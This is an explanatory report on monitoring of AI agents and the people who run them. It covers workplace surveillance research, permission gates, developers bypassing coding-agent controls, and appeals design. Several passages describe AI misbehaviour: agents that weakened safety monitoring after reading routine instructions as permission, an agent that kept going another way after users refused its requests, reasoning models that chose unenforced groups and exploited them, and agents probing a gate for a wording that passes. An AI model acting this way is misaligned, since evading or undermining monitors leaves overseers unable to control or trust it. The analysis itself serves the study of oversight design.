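The shop's clerk is closer to a monitored employee than to a resident of a high-crime area. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies of such employees. The first, a survey of more than 100 US workers, found that monitored workers were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could be because employers monitor the workplaces where people already misbehave.

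In the second study, an experiment with another 200 employees, the researchers told half of them that they would be working under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat on a series of tasks. Those who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat and more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for what they do. In the shop, a clerk might stop reading the agent's drafts because she assumes the gate will catch any problem.

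Monitored people cheated less when they felt fairly treated. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. However, withholding the reward both broke a promise and left people without the money, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fair procedures from the effect of getting paid. The academic version, *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023), accordingly deals with "overall justice". Their article for managers doesn't report how large any of these effects were.

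Other workplace research suggests that the purpose of monitoring matters. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) found that performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring for control, which it contrasts with developmental feedback. The University of East Anglia describes research in which employees who saw their managers' controls as restrictive and punitive reacted by working less hard, staying away or ignoring problems. Ignoring problems would especially damage a system that relies on staff to report what the software misses.

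Monitoring can also deter misconduct, and Thiel and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies in which it deterred specific offences such as theft by restaurant workers. They add that studies in favour of monitoring generally concern offences that bring an immediate response, as when retail workers know they will be fired if a camera catches them stealing. In a field experiment at a call-centre company, Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) varied how often the company appeared to check its employees' claims about their calls. A significant share of employees cheated more when checks seemed rarer. Many others didn't respond, and the difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them.

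MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes intrinsic motivators as conscience-driven and reports that strict monitoring may worsen their attitude toward their employer. Tighter monitoring may therefore deter some employees and alienate others, and its average effect depends on how many there are of each.

### The hidden costs of control

Unlike watching, a gate removes some choices. The closest experiment is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006). One participant, the worker, received 120 points and chose how many to give up for another participant, the manager, who received two points for each one given up. Before the worker chose, the manager could set a minimum or leave the choice free.

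Workers gave less on average when the manager imposed a minimum than when the manager left them free. They gave 12.2 points instead of 25.1 when the available minimum was 5, 17.5 instead of 23.0 when it was 10, and 25.4 instead of 26.7 when it was 20. Weak control was therefore the worst option for the manager, since it offended workers and ruled out only very small contributions. Most workers who reacted negatively said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

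Control in this game makes selfish workers give more, but it can lead other workers to give less. Suppose two workers in ten would give nothing and the other eight would give 30 points each, for an average of 24. A minimum of 10 raises the average by 2 points, because the two selfish workers now have to give 10. If the other eight each give 5 points less in response, that lowers the average by 4 points and the manager loses overall. If they each give only 2 points less, that lowers it by 1.6 and the manager gains slightly.

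Later experiments mostly found a smaller hidden cost. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the original study's low and medium versions four times with 476 students. Many participants gave less when controlled, but the reduction was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of control. Yet when the same students answered a questionnaire about imaginary workplaces, their answers resembled those in the original study. People seem to describe themselves as more offended by control than they are when their own money is at stake.

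Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and this time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. They treat this as a test of hypothetical incentives, and the result is a reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how they would react to a new monitor. But a clerk on a fixed wage is in a somewhat similar position, because working a little less carefully doesn't reduce her pay that day. Hidden costs could therefore be larger in an ordinary office than in the four repetitions with real stakes.

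These results suggest that the shop would do better with a narrow gate that reliably stops serious mistakes than with a broad one that staff can easily get around. They are weaker evidence about fairness, because the managers in the game imposed the minimum without giving a reason, and nobody tested whether an explanation would have reduced the resentment.

### Taxpayers and regulated firms

Operators are usually organisations, but their managers have feelings about regulators and decide how much the organisation cooperates. Evidence from tax offices and inspectors is therefore relevant, although none of it concerns AI.

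In the 1990s, tens of thousands of Australians invested in mass-marketed schemes that promised large tax deductions. From 1998 the Australian Taxation Office disallowed the deductions, some of them several years old, and demanded the tax with penalties and interest. About half of the investors had not settled by mid-2001. Murphy (2004), in *The Role of Trust in Nurturing Compliance*, surveyed 2,292 of the investors. Those who thought the tax office had treated them unfairly trusted it less, and those who trusted it less reported more resistance to its decisions.

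Everyone in the survey had received an unfavourable decision, so the differences between them can't simply reflect who won and who lost. But the amounts they owed varied, and someone facing a ruinous bill may well judge the process more harshly. Many investors had taken the tax office's long silence as a sign that the schemes were legal. An AI regulator could face a similar reaction if it collected operators' logs for years without comment and then fined the operators for what the logs contained.

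*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) compared how well Australian nursing homes met official standards before and after inspections. Compliance improved at homes whose inspectors believed in expressing clear disapproval of violations while treating managers with respect. It fell at homes whose inspectors believed in stigmatising offenders and at homes whose inspectors were tolerant and understanding. The researchers did not assign inspectors at random, so other differences between the homes may have contributed.

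The result for tolerant inspectors is useful because people can easily confuse fairness with leniency. A regulator that ignored the shop's broken gate would give the shop a favourable outcome, but the nursing-home evidence suggests it would do better to insist on a repair and remain courteous.

### Record-keeping for AI accountability

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) studied record-keeping about algorithmic systems, which is much closer to the shop's situation. They use the title term when an organisation reorganises its work to produce the records that someone wants for accountability. The records then affect how people work, sometimes in ways that undermine accountability.

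If employees learn that attendance software counts how often they swipe their cards, some will swipe in and leave again, a practice known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which requires the system to record departures too. Attempts to evade monitoring can therefore lead an employer to collect more data.

The researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who used, built or managed algorithmic systems:

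- 87 said that their organisation recorded information about its system automatically.
- 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of these called the changes positive.
- 22 said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began.
- 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade it.
- 16 said that their organisation had to record information that it would rather not record.

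Some respondents said staff became more careful and took documentation more seriously, while others said staff became depressed or less active in their work. One reported that people had changed data en masse so that it met their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. An auditor would have seen complete records but learned little about the organisation's normal work.

In the survey, 23% is the share of respondents who had noticed resistance in their organisations, not the share of employees who resist, and successful evasion may go unnoticed. Perceived unfairness was not always the reason for resistance. One respondent blamed a lack of technical skill, which calls for training or simpler software. The participants were volunteers from an online research platform, and most had five years' experience or less.

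Chappidi and colleagues also warn that records made to oversee a system can expose the people who use it. Besides the agent's actions, the shop's trace could show which clerk wrote each instruction, how long she took to approve a draft and how often the gate blocked her. A manager could use it to rank the clerks, even though the shop introduced it to protect customers. Only 18% of respondents agreed that data re-use was a concern for their record-keeping, and the researchers suspect that practitioners have not thought enough about the risk. An operator could reduce the risk by barring managers from using traces in performance reviews and telling staff about the ban before logging begins.

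### Whether AI agents respond in a comparable way

AI agents are monitored too, and some experiments have put language models into games about fairness and punishment. None of these experiments directly tests the shop's situation, where a gate wrongly blocks an agent and the agent has to decide what to do next.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experiment multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a player who contributed c tokens earned:

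payoff = 20 − c + 1.6 × (all contributions) ÷ (number of players in the group)

In a group of seven, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the player who contributed it. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by contributing nothing.

Before contributing, each player chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Players in the group with sanctions had a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Each token they spent from it either gave another member one token or took three away.

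| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

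The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that such models systematically chose the group without enforcement and exploited it. That describes o1-mini well, but o3-mini at medium reasoning chose sanctions every time. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

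In the earlier human version of the game, 92.9% of people chose sanctions in the final rounds, a similar rate to the top three models. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. These results don't measure reactions to unfairness, because both groups had open rules that applied equally to everyone. They do suggest that an operator shouldn't let its agents choose whether to run under a monitor.

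AI agents can also punish others. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four language models, with 1,159 adults. Each participant watched someone divide 30 points with another person. The participant had 10 points and could give up some of them, as many as 9 depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Punishing brought no material benefit, so a participant trying only to keep the most points would never do it.

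The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high after that, and cost generally affected them less than it affected people. Both people and models punished more when they were asked to report their emotions before deciding, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people.

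The participants in this experiment were bystanders, so the results don't show how a model responds to its own punishment. They are more relevant to choosing a monitor, because a language model that treated a $1 discrepancy like a $10,000 one, and gave little weight to the cost of blocking, would make poor use of the cost calculation described earlier. Newer models may do better, since o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were more sensitive to cost than the other two models tested.

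### A test for retaliation

In public goods games, some people who contribute little and get punished later retaliate against the contributors. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for retaliation among AI agents. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model played a public goods game for ten rounds. After each round, a player could anonymously spend one token to remove three from another player.

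Teo found almost no sign of this in the models. Across six model sizes, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, where 0 means no relationship. Punishment didn't increase cooperation either. In the comparable human experiments, it raised contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to about 15, but in the models it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

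However, the prompts reproduced in the paper make retaliation unlikely whatever the model's tendencies. The prompt that asks an agent whom to punish lists each player's contribution in the current round, and the prompt that asks how much to contribute shows past contributions and earnings. Neither mentions any punishment the agent received earlier. A language model has no memory of earlier rounds beyond the text it receives, and it can't retaliate for a punishment it doesn't know about. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it knows someone has punished it.

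Another reason for caution is that the software sometimes could not read an agent's answer and counted it as no punishment. Teo thinks this hardly affects the correlations, but such random errors would tend to hide a weak relationship. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Training text, prompts and grievance

Even a clear case of an AI agent retaliating would not show that it felt wronged. Models learn from text that includes many stories of people who resent unfair treatment, as well as academic papers about these games. A model that continues such text will often describe anger and then choose punishment, because the two go together in human writing. The effect of asking for an emotional report in *Outraged AI* fits this explanation, since a decision to punish is a more natural continuation once the text includes an answer describing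 strong negative emotion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise warn against reading their results as evidence of autonomous intent or moral reasoning.

Small changes in wording can also change how much models contribute. Teo gave the same sanction four different names. The 14-billion-parameter model's average contribution ended at 10.7 tokens when the prompt called the sanction "punishment" and at 5.9 when the prompt called it "points". Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions across the models, so offence at being punished doesn't seem to explain the difference.

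*PAVE* shows how far designers can build such behaviour into agents. Yehia and colleagues wanted simulated drivers and pedestrians to break a traffic rule only in a real emergency, and to obey a traffic officer even then. They had the model score how justified breaking the rule was, and instructed it to comply whenever the score fell below a threshold. Without that instruction, the agents made the same kinds of mistakes as ordinary ones. Yehia and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of enforcement among AI agents didn't test whether agents keep complying after enforcement stops, which would matter to an operator whose gate sometimes fails.

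Agents can undermine monitoring without any grievance. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission, and it did not give unfairness as the cause.

A better test would give an agent the same task many times and block the same number of its actions each time. Some blocks would be correct and others plainly wrong, with or without a stated reason, and the agent would always know it had been blocked. If wrong blocks led to more attempts to get around the gate, operators would have a practical reason to avoid them, whatever caused the agent's behavior. The test would need several wordings and several models. It would also need a version in which an ordinary software fault blocked the agent, because an agent may work around anything that stops it from finishing a task.

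Until someone runs such a test, operators should design for procedural fairness mainly because of the people involved. Telling an AI agent why an action was blocked can still help, as it does in Claude Code's auto mode, where the agent usually finds another way to continue. The clerk needs the reason too, so that she can tell her manager about the phone call instead of sending the email from her own account.

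## Why operators keep or abandon a monitoring system

A clerk who tells her manager about a wrongly blocked email gives the shop a chance to fix the rule. If she bypasses the monitoring system instead, the rule stays wrong and the manager may never hear about the mistake.

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and gives complaints more time to work. Hirschman also noticed that easy exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them, and he suspected that the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks.

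The shop exits if it cancels the gate or moves to a mail service that doesn't require one. It uses voice if it asks the gate's maker to change a rule. It might keep the gate through a bad month out of loyalty, for instance because the manager believes customers deserve the protection.

With software, operators can also abandon a monitoring system only in part. They can switch off one control and leave the rest in place, perhaps by writing an exception so broad that it covers nearly everything, or their staff can approve every request without reading it. In both cases, the system still appears to check what the agent does. Abandoning part of a system can also take very little effort. In Claude Code, a keyboard shortcut switches between permission modes. Because this is much quicker than writing a complaint, the makers of a monitor may hear little from the people it annoys most.

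### The condition for staying

An operator has reason to keep a monitoring system if:

V + X > C

V is the system's value to the operator, which can include access to customers or tools that require monitoring, lower liability, cheaper insurance and caught errors. C is the burden the system puts on the operator through false blocks, delay, exposed data and lost discretion, as when a manager can no longer make an exception for a good customer. X is the penalty for leaving the system. If the operator cannot leave, X is in effect unlimited.

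Suppose a company's agents take 20,000 actions a day and its gate wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 100 actions. If staff need three minutes to resolve each block, the work takes five hours a day and, at $50 an hour, costs $250. If they need only 30 seconds, it takes 50 minutes and costs about $42. If the gate is worth $100 a day to the company and the company faces no penalty for dropping it, it should drop the slower version and keep the faster one, even though both make the same mistakes. To save as much staff time through accuracy alone, the gate's maker would have to cut false blocks to a sixth of their current number.

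Approving a request without reading it takes perhaps two seconds, so 100 such approvals a day cost less than $3. The company keeps any insurance or customer account that requires an approval gate, but loses most of the benefit of catching errors. A penalty for abandoning the monitoring system doesn't discourage unread approvals unless somebody can detect them.

The condition can also hold for the company but not for its staff. The five hours come out of the clerks' working day, while the owner gets the lower insurance premium. A company may therefore keep paying for a gate that its employees have stopped using properly.

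### Drug warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have long dealt with imperfect warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and may show an alert. Doctors usually can't refuse to use the ordering system (full exit), but they can easily override most alerts (partial exit).

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

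A high override rate could mean that the alerts are bad or that doctors have stopped reading them. In one of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at nearly the same rate, 77.4% and 78%. But when clinicians checked the overrides, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. The hospital could probably have removed many of the allergy alerts safely, while the kidney alerts were mostly right and doctors ignored them anyway.

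Alert fatigue is probably part of the explanation. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* quotes van der Sijs's definition of it as a mental state in which alerts have taken up so much time and energy that people override relevant ones along with irrelevant ones. Fatigue from one type of alert may also spread to others, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. If the same happens with alerts about AI agents, a shop that adds a fussy rule about the tone of its emails could weaken the refund rule too, because clerks would learn to click through the alerts from both.

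Doctors at two large medical centres overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. A more recent study, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations. Hirschman's concepts of voice and exit suggest why this has continued. A doctor who can dismiss an alert in a second has little reason to campaign for a better one (voice), and the software's maker doesn't lose a customer when she dismisses it (exit).

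Hospital override rates don't transfer directly to AI agents, because a doctor who overrides an alert is defending a decision she has already thought about, while a clerk who approves an agent's action may never have considered it before. Approving an action without reading it is probably more dangerous than overriding an alert.

### Letting people adjust the system

People seem more willing to rely on an imperfect system if they can change its output a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to forecast how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. The groups differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

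| Allowed changes to the model's forecasts | Study 1: chose the model | Study 2: chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 5 points | – | 71% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 2 points | – | 68% |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two points as when they could adjust them by ten, even though two points makes little difference when the model is off by 17.5. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors than those who could not, because more of them relied on the model. In a third study, people who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose it again.

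An email either goes out or doesn't, so a gate has no obvious equivalent of a two-point adjustment to a forecast. The shop could let its manager move the refund limit within a set range, or let each clerk release a few blocked emails a week with a reason. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test anything like this, and releasing a single email might cause harm that a two-point forecasting error would not.

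Giving people more control can also reduce protection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote for themselves stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automatic reviewer. Participants had mostly set their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them later, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions.

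In Claude Code's auto mode, users and organisations can add their own prohibitions, but Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who insists on such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This limit protects people who stay in auto mode, but it also makes leaving the obvious choice for anyone in a hurry.

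### How developers treat controls on coding agents

Software developers have used AI agents more heavily than most people, and many of them bypass the controls. In Anthropic's data from 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

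Some of those rules are sensible, such as automatically approving a command that only lists files, which removes an interruption at almost no risk. But Anthropic also found many overly broad rules, such as approving any program written in Python, which is close to approving everything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. One user had permanently approved a command that starts another Codex agent in "yolo" mode, without the usual restrictions.

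Public settings files give lower figures. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public code repositories that configure AI agents and found broad permissions to run commands in 2.5% of them, or 12.6% of the 533 with the relevant kinds of file. UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) bases its estimate on more than 18,000 public files, though UpGuard sells security products. The studies count different things, and public files don't show what a developer has approved on her own machine. Anthropic's figures come from actual use and are probably the best guide to Claude Code, but not to other agents.

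Some operators never adopt the controls. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found declared limits on permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (about 0.5%), compared with 33% of files for GitHub Actions, an older automation service. Its method for detecting the limits in agent files was fragile, so the true share may be higher.

Salerno and colleagues asked developers about their habits. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

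- 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% that they skim them.
- 20.6% approve requests by default.
- 33.6% have become less careful over time.
- 40.2% sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.
- 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time.

The sample was not random and respondents may overstate how careful they are, so careless approval could be more common than reported. The survey also found demand for controls, with 56.1% wanting finer control over what agents can access and 57.9% wanting a lasting record of what agents had done. A monitor's maker could act on complaints like these. One interviewee objected mainly to having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

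Refusing a request can also seem pointless. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method complied with those refusals. If refusing has no visible effect, people have less reason to read the next request.

Developers of coding agents have responded by asking users for approval less often. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. Automatic review refused seven actions, and the agent found another approach after four of those refusals and stopped to ask a human after the other three. At ten seconds per interruption, users would spend half a minute responding instead of two hours. By April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by text processed, relied on automatic review. Gusto, the payroll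 company, adopted Claude Code's auto mode because approval prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing checks entirely.

Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports a similar pattern. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats include an interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The 7% and the 40% aren't comparable, because a chat can contain many actions. All three companies are describing their own products, and none compared similar teams with and without automatic review to see which kept their controls on. Still, their experience fits the condition for staying, since a large fall in C should keep more people in the system.

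### Monitoring that never interrupts

An operator can avoid interruptions entirely by blocking nothing. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company, which sells software for storing and searching logs, began recording what Cursor's agents did on its employees' computers. In about two months, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

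Before certain actions, Cursor runs a small program that can allow the action, deny it or ask the user. If the program crashes before answering, Cursor allows the action by default. Elastic's program could block actions, but it approves every one before writing to the log, so that a logging fault can't hold up the agent. Elastic reasoned that a rollout that slows developers down "gets uninstalled".

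Elastic also limited the program's intrusion on privacy. The program records commands and file names but not the contents of files, prompts or the model's replies, and only a small team has full access to the results. Before the rollout, the company published an internal page explaining what it would collect and why. Elastic reports that nobody objected to monitoring in principle.

Elastic is describing a system built on its own product, so its account illustrates a low-burden design but doesn't prove that employees, who had not chosen the system, would have abandoned a stricter one. A developer with administrator rights can still remove the program, and one who uses a personal Cursor login can avoid the part of the system that Cursor distributes through company accounts. Elastic can treat it as a warning sign when a busy computer stops sending records, which makes it harder, but not impossible,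 to leave unnoticed.

### Why continued use says little about success

If nobody removes Elastic's program, that may be because it never stops anyone. Suppose 100 operators each run agents that take one harmful action a day in total. A monitor that blocks nothing keeps all 100 operators after a year but prevents no harm. A stricter monitor that blocks 90% of harmful actions but loses 20 operators still prevents 72 harmful actions a day, despite its lower retention.

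A monitor's record can also look better because operators have left. If 90 operators have one violation a month each and another ten have 50 each, the monthly total is 590. If those ten get tired of being blocked and leave, recorded violations fall by 85%, to 90, although nobody's agents behave any better and the worst are now unmonitored.

Even the number of installations can mislead. Elastic's deployment system reported success on every machine, but no records arrived because Cursor reads the relevant settings only when it starts and users had not restarted it. Better measures would be the share of agents' actions that reach the monitor and the share of planted violations that it stops. An operator should also count broad exceptions and approvals given within a second or two, since these show where people have partly abandoned the system while still being listed as subscribers.

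### Who leaves voluntary, market and legal schemes

Monitoring schemes change different parts of the condition, so different operators abandon them. The comparison below is based on that reasoning and has not been tested on AI agents.

| Scheme | What keeps operators in | Who is likely to leave | Likely partial exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Caught errors, lower liability, cheaper insurance | Operators with many blocks, and those whose agents mainly harm outsiders | Switching off the rules that block most often |
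| Condition of market access | Customers or tools they would otherwise lose | Operators who can do without that market or find a laxer one | The weakest settings that pass the check |
| Legal duty | A penalty for leaving | Operators who move abroad, stop using agents or expect to escape notice | Paperwork and unread approvals |

Operators may leave a voluntary scheme because the monitor blocks their agents too often, whether they are careful operators getting many false blocks or reckless ones getting many correct blocks. The scheme therefore tends to keep the operators who needed it least. Some operators never join, like the many companies outside the White House accord.

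Operators may keep a monitor that isn't worth its price on its own if they need it for market access. The company in the earlier example lost $150 a day on the slow gate. If its payment service required a gate, the company would keep the gate as long as switching payment services would cost more than that. A small business with only one possible supplier has little choice, but a large one can negotiate an exemption or threaten to leave. The risk of losing customers also limits how strict a supplier can be. Google and Yahoo kept their requirement for bulk email senders easy to meet by accepting a policy that blocks nothing.

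Operators are probably least likely to abandon monitoring openly when the law requires it, so more of the reluctant ones will stay and look for ways to avoid part of it, much as doctors do with drug alerts. Some small businesses may give up useful agents because they can't afford to comply. Even when an employer can't avoid monitoring, its employees can, by using agents it hasn't approved. Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have done this, citing a survey it commissioned of more than 1,700 data security professionals. The figure is rough because those professionals may not know what their colleagues do. If a shop clerk pastes a customer's complaint into an agent on her own phone, the email she sends won't pass through the shop's gate or appear in its logs, even if both are working properly.

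## How appeals and feedback should be designed

Appeals can help keep people inside a monitoring system. If a manager can reverse a wrong block within minutes, a clerk whose email was blocked has less reason to finish it with an agent on her own phone. Appeals also provide what Leventhal called correctability, and give the gate's maker examples of its mistakes. But an appeal needs a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and has the power to reverse it. Neither a comment box nor running the email through the same classifier again qualifies.

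### Contesting a decision and adapting to it

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better result next time.

Suppose the gate has again blocked an email confirming a refund that the manager approved by phone. It displays the message "This email would have gone out if it had not mentioned a refund." The explanation is true and easy to understand, and it offers the clerk recourse, since she can delete the mention of the refund, but it gives her no grounds for contesting the block. She also needs to know that the gate checked the agent's path for an approval and found none, so that she can point to the phone call.

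Recourse takes the decision as correct, so both sides can cooperate, but contesting a decision is adversarial, and whoever made it may lose by releasing the information. Most decisions have many true "if it had not" explanations, so a monitor's owner can choose the ones that make a block look reasonable. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own variations. For example, the clerk could ask whether the same email would pass with the manager's approval attached. The limit would be important for AI agents, because an agent with unlimited tries could find a wording that gets a forbidden promise past the gate.

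Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a formal account that separates three decisions. Applied to a gate, they are:

- **The normatively correct decision** is to block if the email really breaks the rule.
- **The epistemically correct decision** is to block if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability of a violation given accurate facts x, and τ is the threshold that the operator has accepted.
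- **The actual decision** is to block if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the monitor's estimate and x̃ is the information it has, which may be wrong.

A block can be justified by the evidence available at the time and still stop a harmless email. At a threshold as low as the 0.5% in the earlier example, most blocked emails may be harmless, and the operator has accepted this in advance. A reviewer who checked only whether the monitor had applied its threshold properly would uphold nearly all the blocks, so reviewers should establish what happened in the particular case.

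Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods can show only that a model makes errors somewhere near a case, which is too weak a reason to reverse the decision itself. They identify three kinds of evidence that are strong enough:

- **Incorrect feature values.** The order record contains an old address for the customer, so the gate treats her as a stranger.
- **Neglected overruling evidence.** The manager approved the refund by phone, and the gate has no record of the call.
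- **Predictive multiplicity.** Several classifiers with equally good test results disagree about the email, so the block depends on which one the shop happened to install.

The last of these seems weaker for a gate than for the loan decisions they mostly discuss. If three equally good monitors give conflicting predictions about whether a command will delete a customer database, a person should review the command before anyone releases it.

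Reviewers also need two standards of proof. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. If the clerk says the manager approved the refund, that should be enough to get a review, but the email should be released only if the manager confirms the approval.

### Who needs to appeal

Operators and their staff appeal because a monitor has stopped or suspended their agent, but affected third parties need to be able to challenge actions that the monitor allowed. For example, if the shop's agent sends a customer's home address to a stranger and the gate allows it, the customer has no block to appeal against.

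*User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, an association of people who work in content moderation, describes the same two groups on online platforms: people whose posts the platform penalised, and people who reported a post and disagree with the response. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets both groups contest decisions. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that this right also covers rejected reports of illegal content.

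People use this right. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body in Dublin that reviews disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), 39% of its eligible disputes in the year to March 2026 came from people who wanted a platform to take something down. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 63% of these cases, compared with 52% of cases about posts the platform had removed. An appeals system open only to people whose posts had been removed would have missed the kind of case where the platforms did worse.

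### The parts of a working appeal

| Part | The clerk, whose email the gate blocked | The customer, whose address the agent sent to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An immediate message that the gate is holding the email | A message that an AI agent disclosed her address |
| Identifier | A number that links the block to the trace | A number that she can quote to the shop or a regulator |
| Reasons | The rule, and the approval that the gate could not find | What the agent did, and why the gate allowed it |
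| Evidence | The steps that the gate read | The steps that concern her, without other customers' data |
| Reviewer | Her manager | Someone outside the shop |
| Deadline | Minutes | Days, or hours if the stranger has not yet opened the email |
| Remedy | The email goes out and the shop corrects the rule | Deletion of the address, compensation and a corrected rule |
| In the meantime | The email stays on hold | The agent may not send addresses |

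The process can easily fail the customer at the notice stage, because she may never learn what happened. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents and found only one that clearly described a way to challenge an action.

An identifier for the decision takes little effort to include and saves a lot of work. TSPA notes that when a platform puts an appeal link in a penalty notice, the link supplies most of the information needed to start the appeal. Someone who writes to a general email address has to explain which decision she means, and staff have to find it.

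A reviewer must be independent of the other side of the dispute, so the right person depends on who is appealing. The manager is a reasonable judge of a dispute between the clerk and the gate, but not of one between the customer and the shop. The reviewer also needs information that the gate lacked. TSPA points out that a review that copies the original gives consistent results but is likely to repeat a mistake that the original process caused. A manager who read only the trace would miss the approval, as the gate did.

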